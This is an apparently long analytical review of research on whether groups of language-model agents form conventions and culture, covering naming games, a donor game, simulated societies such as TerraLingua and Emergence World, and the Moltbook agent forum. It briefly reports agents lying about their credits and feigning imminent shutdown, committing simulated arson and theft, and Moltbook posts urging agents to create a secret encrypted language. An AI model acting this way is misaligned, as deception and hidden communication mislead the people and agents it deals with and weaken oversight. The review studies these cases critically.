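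Interaction could strengthen a bias, create one or reverse one. For example, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable in this game. Groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

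The method also weakens the claim that the bias belongs only to the group. A single agent looks unbiased when its memory is empty, but its bias often appears when researchers give it a made-up history, as Flint and colleagues did for all 1,365 memories. Researchers could therefore calculate a group's behavior from tests of a single agent. Lee and colleagues' definition of a society requires patterns that can't be explained by examining each member separately, and the naming game doesn't obviously meet that condition. It does pass the interaction test, because an agent playing alone would never acquire these histories.

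Agreement by itself is not a sign of much intelligence. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a much older model of the naming game, in which each agent follows a few fixed rules, reproduced their groups' path to consensus well. In Language Log's *Agentic culture*, the linguist Mark Liberman notes that for half a century researchers have produced patterns resembling culture and economics with programs that nobody considers intelligent. He expects AI agents to develop unplanned norms too, and thinks these could be dangerous.

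Using a language model can make agreement harder. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) changed one step of the older model by having a language model answer yes or no to whether a word was already on an agent's list. At the highest setting for randomness, Microsoft's Phi-3 answered "no" about 70% of the time when the word was on the list. At the lowest setting, 150 Phi-3 agents still had not agreed after 175,000 interactions, although the paper's abstract claims that consensus always occurred. Oddly, the agents did better with more randomness, because at the lowest setting each one accumulated 30 or more words and the group could not narrow them down.

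*From Signals to Structure* (2026) reports that how agents store past interactions determines whether those interactions become stable conventions. The scaffold's designer chooses the storage method, so even an unplanned convention depends partly on a human decision.

### Whether the models were repeating what they had read

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the naming game doesn't show spontaneous conventions. Language models have probably trained on the many published papers about games of this kind, so the agents might be reproducing how players usually behave. Disguising the game with random letters would not help much if the model can still recognise its structure.

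Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by describing it to 14 of them, ten times each, and asking whether it resembled anything in social science, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. They predicted less often that everyone would agree, though many did.

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes agents keep the last name they matched on, so further matches on it are trivial. This seems to be the weaker objection, because the published prompt shows the model its last five interactions, including the failures, and the model still has to choose a name.

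In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy for two players but a bad one for a group, because if every pair stuck to its first successful name, the population would remain divided among several names. They also asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. The models always answered that there were only two players, so they were apparently not reproducing a result about populations. A script that ends in agreement also doesn't explain why committed agents could overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandoned one unprompted.

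The reply convincingly rebuts the idea that the models had memorised the outcome of the whole experiment. The agents did form a convention by interacting, but they may have already learned in training how to reach one. At least in its second interaction, Llama 3.1 repeated a successful choice 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. It could easily have learned both habits from human writing, and together they account for most of the agreement.

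Someone who wants to know whether agents in use today will develop conventions can mostly ignore this problem, because those agents have trained on the same papers. But the claim that machines have started to invent their own culture depends on where their habits came from, which is hard to establish without controlling what the model trained on. Studies of people have a similar problem. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

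### Cooperation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would learn to give up resources to help others, a sacrifice that agreeing on a letter does not require. In their donor game, 12 agents start with ten units each. In every round, the software pairs the agents and makes one in each pair the donor. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. All the agents benefit if they all give, but each does better by keeping its own units while the others give.

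No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't return the favour. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to give only if its reputation affects how others treat it, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity. Donors can see what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what the agent that received that gift had given before, and so on, up to three steps back. After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write modified strategies of their own, and join the survivors in the next generation. Each run lasts ten generations.

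Vallinder and Hughes ran this experiment five times with each of three models. With GPT-4o, average resources fell over the generations in every run. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose in several runs and then collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that improved on average, but two of its five runs failed. In those two runs, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its resources, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful runs. They suggest that a group needs a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

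They also let donors spend some of their own resources to take resources away from recipients, because such punishment can help people keep cooperating. This option seemed to help Claude agents somewhat, but Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

The successful Claude runs look like cumulative culture, since new agents learned from earlier ones and the group got better results than the first generation had. A bias in how Claude revises strategies would be a simpler explanation. If Claude tends to make a strategy slightly more generous whenever it is asked to modify one, generosity will rise whether or not the generous agents do better. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule out this explanation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses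 the same problem by adding a neutral condition without selection, and the donor game needs the same control.

The strategies also became more complicated, but not necessarily better. One first-generation Claude agent started by giving 40% and then followed the average of the recent donations it could see. By the tenth generation, a strategy started at 62%, weighted those donations at 76%, 19% and 5%, and gave 7% more in the final 14% of rounds. The last rule had no effect because agents never know how many rounds are left, so inheritance can evidently preserve useless rules along with useful ones.

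All three models are from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models are more capable, but not necessarily more cooperative. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), more recent models tended to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones when agents put their own gain first. Populations were more likely to settle into a bad outcome when they were larger and when the benefits of cooperation were smaller. This was a different test, so it doesn't show how newer models would do in the donor game, but it does suggest that progress in AI won't automatically give agent societies better norms.

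### Passing text from model to model

In a transmission chain, one model rewrites a text, the next receives only the rewritten version and rewrites that, and so on, as in the game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez and colleagues did this with stories. According to Vallinder and Hughes's summary, the stories changed in bursts, much as they do when people pass them on, and became more alike when more of the models could exchange texts. Changing the rewriting instructions changed how the models behaved. In a similar study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), models favoured social and negative information, as people do, and may have picked up this bias from human writing.

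These studies show what tends to survive repeated rewriting, but they are poor tests of interaction. If every link in the chain is a copy of the same model with no memory, passing a story through ten agents is the same as asking one model to rewrite it ten times. Perez and colleagues' design also didn't select for better stories, so the stories had no particular reason to improve.

Vallinder and Hughes also mention a study by Nisioti and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to accumulation. Agents played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, which they can then combine to make others. Groups became better at finding new items when their agents were connected in the right pattern. However, the game's designers chose all the combinations in advance, and a model could have been trained on online lists of them.

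By contrast, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the range of ideas in a group of language models reliably shrinks. If this holds, the group would lose the variation it needs for progress in Henrich's model. James Evans, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote the argument that the next intelligence explosion will be social.

### Three agents with a decaying memory

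The agents in the naming game carry their memories from round to round. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, tested whether a group could preserve anything without such memory. They gave three agents a shared store of text and a way to send messages. Each agent began every cycle afresh, with instructions to be curious and creative, to "Explore and play!", and to continue its work. Traces of earlier work remained only in the store and the agents' inboxes.

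Both of these decayed. Letters and digits became increasingly likely to turn into random characters as an entry aged, and the software deleted the entry after about 16 cycles. To keep something for longer, an agent had to read it, make sense of what was left and write it again. Agents had to rewrite a name at least six times for it to last all 100 cycles of a run.

Jones and Hauert carried out ten runs. Half used two copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2 and one of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and in the other half Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced one of the Kimi agents. The agents wrote between 75,000 and 149,000 words per run, about as much as a novel, much of it about imaginary worlds. They also developed different ways to manage the store. In some runs they kept adding to a few large entries, so much of what they read was already corrupt. In others they wrote summaries every cycle and read them in the next.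 In two runs they created hundreds of entries with descriptive titles. They never opened many of these entries, but the list of titles itself served as a kind of memory.

The researchers measured persistence in two ways:

- They looked for names, phrases and invented words that appeared in only one run, at least ten times over at least 20 cycles, with no gap longer than ten. Some names lasted for almost the whole run.
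- They cut the text into passages of 1,000 characters, converted each into numbers that represent its meaning, and looked for sequences of passages that resembled earlier sequences. In all ten runs, these patterns extended beyond 15 cycles more strongly than in shuffled versions of the same text.

This is fairly good evidence that information outlasted both the agents and the original records. Later agents could only have got most of it from what earlier ones had written, so it is culture in a minimal sense. But some of the continuity could come from the models' own tendencies. To account for this, Jones and Hauert excluded words that appeared in more than one run, but with only ten runs, a word that a model uses occasionally could easily appear in just one.

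They also claim that complexity increased over time, but their measurements show only that content persisted. A story can mention the same city for 80 cycles without becoming better or more intricate. A high score for recurring sequences can also mean repetitive text, and the agents' writing scored higher on this measure than the human books in the comparison. The experiment doesn't show accumulation, because no one tested whether an agent in cycle 100 could do anything that an agent in cycle 1 could not.

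The main experiment had no single-agent condition, so it doesn't show that the group was necessary. One agent leaving notes for itself might have produced the same worlds and filing systems. Jones and Hauert acknowledge that they didn't vary the rate of decay, so they can't say whether the pressure to rewrite caused any of these results.

### Which of the five tests a laboratory can meet

Authorship is relatively easy to establish in a laboratory, because the logs record which agent wrote each word and no human can pose as an agent. But the experimenter still greatly influences what the agents write. Jones and Hauert found that agents without a directive such as "Explore and play!" tended to check the empty store and conclude that they had nothing to do. Agents told to research, create and play tended to start with project management or imitation academic papers.

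A laboratory experiment with the right control can also test whether interaction changes agents' behaviour. The naming game, which has the best control so far, shows that agents can change each other's behaviour when the software makes them respond to each other thousands of times. Agents on a public network such as Moltbook may influence one another far less.

An experiment could also test accumulation, but it would need a task with an objective score and no published solution, and a control group of agents that inherit nothing. It would also help to run it long enough to see whether the gains continue, perhaps in one of the larger existing simulated worlds.

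None of these designs can test self-support, because the experimenters paid for every run, up to $10.21 each in the donor game, and ended it on a schedule. The designs can't show capability feedback either, because nothing the agents wrote changed a model's weights. In the tenth generation, Claude was the same model as in the first, with better or worse advice in its prompt.

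## Simulated societies of language-model agents

The naming game gives agents one small decision to make. In a simulated society, agents have a place to live, a supply of food or money and dozens of possible actions, and researchers watch what they do over many turns. Their behaviour is much richer, but researchers also have many more opportunities to suggest that behaviour to them, sometimes without meaning to.

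### How a simulated society works

The world is a database with rules for changing it. A turn usually goes like this:

1. The software looks up what is near an agent, how much energy it has left and what is in its memory.
2. It writes this into a prompt, along with the rules, the agent's character and the actions available.
3. The model chooses an action and may also write a message or a note for later.
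4. The software checks whether the rules allow the action and updates the database.

An agent's energy is a number that falls over time and rises when the agent eats or pays. If it reaches zero, the agent dies, meaning the software stops calling the model under that agent's name. The model itself is unchanged and often runs all the other agents too.

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a virtual town of 25 agents. Each started with a paragraph about its job, character and relationships. The software recorded everything an agent observed and put the most recent, important and relevant entries into its prompt. In the best-known result, the agents invited each other to a Valentine's Day party. The researchers had given one agent the idea of holding the party and another the idea of running for mayor, and the agents spread the news. After two simulated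 days, 13 agents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidate. In ablation tests, which remove a component to see what it contributes, agents without the components for planning and reflection gave less believable answers in interviews. These tests assessed agents individually, so they don't show what made the news spread.

In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera ran up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. Agents who shared the goal of building a village took up different jobs, such as farming and guarding. When the researchers removed the components that keep track of other agents' intentions, the jobs became less distinct and didn't last, so the division of labour probably depended on the agents responding to each other. The agents also had taxes and a religion, but these are weaker examples of agents organizing themselves. The researchers wrote the tax law and added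 agents with instructions to campaign for or against it. The religion was Pastafarianism, an existing parody religion, and it spread from priests whom the researchers had told to convert others. This can show how a religion spreads among agents, but not that agents would start one.

### TerraLingua

Researchers at the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin planted much less in the experiments reported in *TerraLingua* (2026). Their world is a 50-by-50 grid with food on some squares. Twenty agents, all running on a fairly small DeepSeek model, each start with 50 units of energy and lose one per turn. Stepping on food restores energy. An agent can also give energy to a neighbour, take some from a neighbour, or use its own energy to produce offspring, which inherit its personality traits with random changes. Every agent dies after 100 turns, however well it eats. A run ends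 after 3,000 turns, or earlier if the population dies out.

An agent's memory is a short note to itself that it rewrites every turn. It can also leave artifacts on the grid. These are texts of up to 500 tokens (a few hundred words), and the agent can make them permanent, though other agents can read, edit, take or destroy them. Since the model's weights never change, anything a population learns over several lifetimes must be passed on through artifacts or through messages between agents whose lives overlap.

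The researchers compared eight conditions, with five runs of each. These are the averages for five of them:

| Condition | Difference from the core condition | Turns the population lasted | Artifacts per agent | Deepest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | none | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
| Long memory | agents see the last 20 turns, not just one | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| No motivation | prompt contains only the rules | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 |
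| Abundance | plentiful food and a 20-turn memory | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |
| Inert | agents cannot read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |

A lineage is a chain of artifacts that each draw on the one before. Suppose an agent writes a note about food, a second agent copies it and adds a location, and a third merges that version with another agent's map. The third artifact has a depth of two. Because a run can produce thousands of artifacts, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to trace the links. For each new artifact, the model reviewed what the creator had seen, remembered and written in its reasoning, and judged which earlier artifacts the creator had reused, modified or directly referred to. Only links with a confidence of at least 0.7 count toward lineage depth.

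The researchers claim that the agents developed cumulative culture. The best evidence for this is the difference between chains of 175 and 51 links, which is more convincing because the inert populations lasted longer and so had more time to build long chains. Agents can take only one action per turn and live for at most 100 turns, so no single agent could have made a chain of 175 links. Some of these texts must have passed from one agent to another, and the longest chains probably spanned several generations.

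Lineages in the inert condition still reached a depth of 51, although no agent could see an artifact after making it. Agents might have repeated themselves from memory or picked up ideas from messages, or Claude might have identified links that did not exist. A depth of 175 therefore doesn't mean that agents read and extended an artifact 175 times.

More importantly, a long lineage need not contain any improvement, since a hundred revisions of a food list can leave it no more useful. The researchers' other two measures of culture don't settle this either:

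- Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 compared with everything already in that world. Most scored 0. An artifact that read "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5, because it appeared at the very start.
- A complexity score combined the rarity of the words, how hard the text was to compress, how unpredictable it was to an older language model, and how deeply its sentences nested. The core condition scored 0.68 and the inert condition 0.60. The highest score, 0.73, came from a condition in which the prompt encouraged creativity and populations lasted 108 turns on average, barely longer than one lifetime. There was hardly any time for culture to build up across generations, so the score must mostly reflect something else.

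Neither measure tests whether later agents were better at anything. Survival is a crude test of this, and the populations that could not read artifacts survived about 580 turns longer than those in the core condition. The researchers suggest that these agents had less to process. That may well be right, but it implies that the culture did the agents more harm than good. In Henrich's model, by contrast, culture is worth having because it makes people more skilled.

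The researchers also conclude that a longer memory doesn't help culture, because populations with longer memories died sooner and each agent wrote less. But those populations also produced the deepest lineages of any condition, in less than half the time. With only five runs per condition, it is hard to conclude more than that the effect of memory depends on how culture is measured. The claim that plentiful food made agents more aggressive is also hard to assess, because the abundance condition changed their memory as well.

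TerraLingua is good evidence that agents can pass on texts that outlast any one of them, and that later agents use these texts. For example, one agent left markers to find its own way around, and others later used them to find food. This meets the definition of culture, but the evidence that the culture was cumulative is still weak.

In July 2026 Cognizant opened a version of TerraLingua to the public, and a week later it published a collection of stories from it. *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes a family of agents that wrote nearly 6,000 poems, a revolt against breeding quotas, and a religion with more than 2,550 rules, most of which a group calling itself the Destroyers then burned. Cognizant claims that nobody designed any of these behaviours, but also reports that staff had planted the joke scripture from which the religion grew. An agent that robbed a newborn was named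 bad_troll, which may have encouraged the behaviour. The company chose the most remarkable stories from a very large number of interactions and had no comparison group, so they are best treated as anecdotes.

### Emergence World

The start-up Emergence AI developed Emergence World, in which ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations, New York's weather and access to real news. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town that differed only in the model behind the agents. Four copies each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

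Agents have over 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places. Their memory includes a log of events, a diary and a record of their relationships. They start with three credits, which they need to restore their energy. To earn more, they present their achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. Proposals pass with the support of 70% of agents, and can change the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent.

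Each run lasted about 15 days. The table combines the paper with the developer's first report, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed false claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 3 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
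| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) | 183 | 0 | 4 |

Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as a largely stable democratic society with zero crime. But "crime" here means only punching, stealing and arson, and Claude agents lied about money more often than the other agents did. They told several neighbours that they had no credits and were about to shut down, although the ledger showed they had some. The democracy is also questionable, because 98% of votes were in favour.

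These results come from one run per town, which Emergence AI considered representative. It ran each version "several times" and found the same broad pattern, but did not say how many times or publish figures for the other runs. A single arsonist can change how every other agent in a town behaves, so the ten agents are not ten independent trials. Akkil and colleagues therefore make no statistical claims about which model is better. They also used cheaper models, including a version of Grok without step-by-step reasoning, so the early deaths may be weak evidence about either company's best models.

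Even the number of crimes is uncertain. The first report gives 352 for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown includes 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, while elsewhere the paper gives 56 for the same run.

Akkil and colleagues claim that agents pick up norms from their neighbours, which they call normative drift. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves, but in the mixed town they had three recorded violations, all by one agent, Kade. Flora, an agent running on Gemini, had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. This seems more like retaliation than normative drift, since Kade did not rob anyone else.

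The violation counts are also very small. Kade had three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 in the Claude town. Even if its underlying rate had been the same in both towns, the chance of no violations in the Claude town would have been about 26%.

Grok agents changed much more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions to 0.4% in the mixed town. Calmer neighbours may have caused this, but only three Grok agents lived there, and they filled only three of the ten roles. Crime in the mixed town as a whole levelled off after a steep rise, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, given in the first report, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

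### Where the behaviour came from

Much of the behaviour that looks spontaneous closely matches the prompts. In Emergence World, Flora's role was to push for taxes and penalties, with the ultimate goal of an economy "where doing nothing is expensive". On the first day in the Claude town, Flora proposed a tax on inaction. In the mixed town, an agent called Lovely built a brick monument to dead agents and published a statistical study that cited earlier papers by agents. Lovely's instructions were to preserve the town's history and create rituals, and every agent's prompt called scientific exploration the "richest calling" in this world. Akkil and colleagues nevertheless regard the research as self-organised. The agents worked out the details, such as making four predictions in advance, but the general idea came from the developers.

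The prompts also drew attention to violence. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. Another agent, Anchor, had instructions to manufacture conflict, including by physical confrontation. But whether agents chose violence depended heavily on the model. The same instructions led to no crimes in one town and 683 in another, and in the mixed town Anchor committed only three, compared with Flora's 114. Each prompt also named the agent's model, so some agents may have behaved as they thought that model would.

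TerraLingua offers a better test because it varied the prompt itself. The standard prompt told agents that they had no set goal, but suggested exploring, cooperating, competing and fighting, and hinted at hidden rules. Removing this passage reduced the number of artifacts per agent from 5.3 to 2.3, but the deepest lineages fell only from 175 to 152. Much of the agents' output therefore depended on the encouragement, but their habit of building on earlier texts did not. When a passage urged them to create and innovate, agents wrote 9.6 artifacts each but neglected food and reproduction, and the population soon died out.

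A simulation's rules also affect how its agents behave. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) highlights the farewell notes that agents left shortly before dying, and points out that nothing required them. But the software showed each agent every turn how long it had left to live, and a model trained on many stories about death needs little further prompting to write a farewell note.

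In another run, an agent ordered everyone to report to a certain square, and other agents responded with artifacts containing manifestos for freedom. The researchers had included dominance among the agents' personality traits, partly to offset the models' tendency to cooperate. The manifestos probably draw heavily on human politics, and one included a phrase in Chinese, a language in the model's training data. The data-leakage objection to the naming game is stronger here because the internet contains far more manifestos than coordination experiments.

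The agents also tended to imagine institutions that the world could not support. One artifact, which Claude rated 4 out of 5 for novelty, announced an "Energy Sharing Hub" that would transfer ten units of energy when activated. Artifacts in TerraLingua are only text, so activating the hub would have done nothing. The prompt may have caused this, because it mentioned "artifact effects" that the agents had yet to discover.

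Interaction between the agents explains mostly who did what to whom and which texts survived. Kade stole from Flora because Flora had burned Kade's home, and later agents followed path markers because an earlier one had left them. A single agent could not have produced these effects, but they are more modest than the invention of law, religion or science, which the models already knew about.

### Whether any society continued without its operators

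Akkil and colleagues treat a town as a "self-sustaining society" if it ends with at least its original ten agents. The Claude and Gemini towns meet that standard, but it is a very low one. No town created a new agent. The survivors in the mixed town came closest. They passed a proposal to add an agent called Lux and wrote a welcome letter about how its arrival would change everything. The system marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared, and the agents could not fix the problem themselves.

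The towns did not become much more capable either. Across all five, agents added two tools to the shared catalogue and used them nine times in total, while they added 59 constitutional articles. Several service agents that residents could not see ran the town hall, checked code and wrote the newspaper.

TerraLingua's populations can reproduce, but they still tend to die out. With plentiful food, they lasted 419 turns on average, or about four lifetimes. Even a society that lasted forever would depend on its operators, because its food comes from a random number generator rather than the agents' work, and energy in the simulation does not pay for real electricity. Cognizant and Emergence AI supplied the computers and paid to run the models, and the agents could do nothing to replace them.

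AI Village comes closer to the real world. The non-profit project AI Digest started it in April 2025 with four agents. Each had its own computer and internet access, and they shared a group chat that the public could watch. Their first task was to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they raised about $2,000 in a month. They later organised a small event in a San Francisco park, with people helping in person. AI Digest has continued the project with newer models and new goals.

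This run is much longer than the other simulations, and its results are harder to dismiss as make-believe because the donations were real. But the money went to charity rather than to the agents' computing bills. AI Digest also chose the agents' goals and decided when they ran, at first only a few hours a day.

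## Moltbook, a public network of AI agents

Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called submolts. Its rules allow people to read but not to write. Anyone can connect an agent, whereas in the simulated towns one operator started every agent and wrote every prompt. Moltbook is therefore less artificial than a simulation, but it is much harder to study because outsiders can't see what an owner has told an agent to do.

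### How an agent joins and why it posts

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how such an agent joins:

1. Its owner installs Moltbook's "skill", a text file of instructions for using the site.
2. The agent registers an account with a single request to Moltbook's server.
3. The owner confirms by email and with a post on X that the agent is theirs.
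4. Following the skill file, the agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of chores that OpenClaw works through every 30 minutes by default.

At each check-in, the agent downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and follows the steps in it. It looks at the feed and may comment or write a post. It earns nothing for this, but the instructions urge it to "be the friend who shows up" and suggest topics, such as something it helped its human with that day.

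An agent can therefore post for weeks without anyone typing a prompt. But it posts because its owner installed one file and Moltbook's staff wrote another. The staff can change their file at any time, and every agent that follows it will behave differently from its next check-in.

### What drew attention

More than 150,000 agents registered in the first three days. On 29 January, one of them announced that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain". This began Crustafarianism, a religion about lobsters and moulting that was also a joke about OpenClaw's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. Another agent founded the Claw Republic, the "first government & society of molts", and wrote its manifesto. Other posts declared humanity obsolete, and one widely shared post urged agents to create their own encrypted language.

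Karpathy called the forum one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen, and Musk then made his remark about the early stages of the singularity. Karpathy later called it "a dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their computers. His two judgements are compatible, since something can be both remarkable and unsafe to install, but newspapers quoted the first far more readily.

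The blogger Scott Alexander collected his favourite posts in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. The most popular post at the time described a routine coding job. The second most popular was a complaint in Chinese from an agent that kept forgetting things and had registered a duplicate account after forgetting the first. Alexander thought the site was somewhere between AIs imitating a social network and AIs having one. He warned that a person might have initiated any particularly interesting post, but argued that too many comments appeared too quickly for people to have typed everything. When he asked his own copy of Claude to take part, its comments were much like the others.

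The programmer Simon Willison told The New York Times that the posts were "complete slop" and, much like Mollick, attributed them to the science fiction in the models' training data. But he also took the forum as evidence that agents had become significantly more powerful in the previous few months. His position is reasonable, because registering an account and posting to a website on a schedule is a real capability, even if the posts are worthless.

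Alexander's small experiment raises doubts about whether these posts show a culture. If a newly arrived Claude writes the same sort of comment as the agents already there, it may not have needed to learn anything from them.

### Who wrote the posts

In early February, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key in Moltbook's public code that let anyone read and change the site's database. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, or about 88 agents for each owner. 404 Media had already reported that an outsider could take control of any agent on the site. A post under an agent's name during those first days might therefore have come from the agent, its owner or a stranger.

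Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour by using the times of the posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post will do so at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Here are two invented agents with the same average gap:

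| Agent | Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 17, 1 | 4 | 6.50 | 1.63 |

Ning Li classified agents with a value below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. A would therefore count as autonomous and B as human-influenced.

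The data covered the site's first two weeks, with 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents. Only 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for classification, so the other 82% were left unclassified. Of those classified, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. The human-influenced group was therefore about 5,400 agents, or about a tenth of all agents in the data.

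Ning Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral subjects, classified its author, and compared how common each subject was before and after the site went offline for security fixes.

| Subject | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in share of posts after the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5 times |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9 times |
| Cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.5 times |
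| Hostility to humans | ambiguous | 7.2 times |
| "My human" | unknown | 3.9 times |
| Secret languages | unknown | 1.6 times |

None of the subjects began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Ning Li concluded that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven. That may be right, but this is weak evidence for it, because only four of the agents that first posted on these subjects had been classified. Only 15.3% of all classified agents counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

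### Problems with the timing method

The most serious problem is that an agent can post irregularly without a person's help. Suppose an agent checks in at regular intervals and has a fixed chance p of posting each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). An agent that posts at a quarter of its check-ins gets 0.87, which is ambiguous, and it would have to post at more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous. The instructions let each agent decide whether to post, so many agents that nobody was prompting probably failed this test.

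An owner who turns off a laptop at night causes an even larger error. If an agent posts every hour from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. and then stops until the next morning, it has nine one-hour gaps for every 15-hour gap. Its coefficient of variation is 1.75, well inside the human-influenced range.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found something similar among the 100 most active agents still running in early March. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, but most of their gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the busiest agent had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so these accounts were clearly automated. The comparison with Ning Li's study isn't exact, because Li used only posts and they also counted comments.

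Ning Li did not know which agents had acted alone, so the method needed an independent check. In an earlier version of the paper, dated five days before, the human-influenced share was 36.8%. Irregular posters in that version also had more promotional content and were more likely to have owners with no followers on X. With more data and a higher minimum number of posts, the share rose to 54.8% and both associations disappeared.

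That left the outage as the main check. When the site restarted, owners had to reconnect their agents, and Ning Li reports that 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But Ning Li describes a 44-hour shutdown from the evening of 31 January to 3 February, a period of about 68 hours. A 44-hour shutdown would have ended on 2 February, and Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, recorded 19,753 active agents on that day. If the site was already back, the agents in Ning Li's sample were not the first to return. Elsewhere in the paper, Ning Li claims that the autonomous agents resumed before the human operators did, which is the opposite of the result for the first six hours.

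The falls after the outage don't show that humans wrote the posts either. Ning Li attributes the phrase "my human" to the platform because it appeared in Moltbook's own instructions, yet its share fell more than Crustafarianism's. Promotional posts rose from 20% to 28% of the total over the same period, which would reduce the share of most other subjects even if agents wrote about them as often as before.

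Astral Codex Ten reports that a user called rk says his agent started the submolt for Crustafarianism, a lobster religion, "while I slept". An owner has an obvious reason to say this, but the claim is consistent with the irregular timing that Ning Li found. Even if it is true, rk may have earlier given the agent instructions or a personality that made a lobster religion likely.

The evidence for human manipulation is better for the volume of comments. Ning Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first nine days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The obvious explanation is that one person was running a script. The number of comments on Moltbook is therefore a very poor measure of how much its agents were talking to each other.

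Language models probably wrote most of the text on Moltbook, and people probably chose a substantial but unknown share of the subjects. No published method can reliably identify the posts whose text or subject came from a person, so a striking post from the site can't serve as evidence of what agents do by themselves.

### Whether the agents influenced each other

Even if autonomous agents had written every post, they might not have been responding to one another. Li and colleagues tested this with 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February. They converted each post into numbers that represent its meaning, as Jones and Hauert did with their agents' writing. Two posts have a similarity of 1 if they have the same meaning and near 0 if they are unrelated.

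They first asked whether the forum as a whole was converging. They averaged each day's posts to find their centre, or centroid, and compared the centroids of different days. After the first few days, the similarity between centroids was close to 1, but the average similarity between individual posts stayed low.

Both can be true if, for example, ten unrelated topics each account for a tenth of the posts every day. The daily centroids are then identical, with a similarity of 1, but two posts picked at random have a one in ten chance of sharing a topic, so the average similarity between posts is 0.1. Moltbook had a stable mix of subjects, and agents did not crowd into a few of them. This is weak evidence about whether the agents influenced each other, because thousands of agents that never read each other's posts would also produce a stable mix if they ran on the same models with the same instructions.

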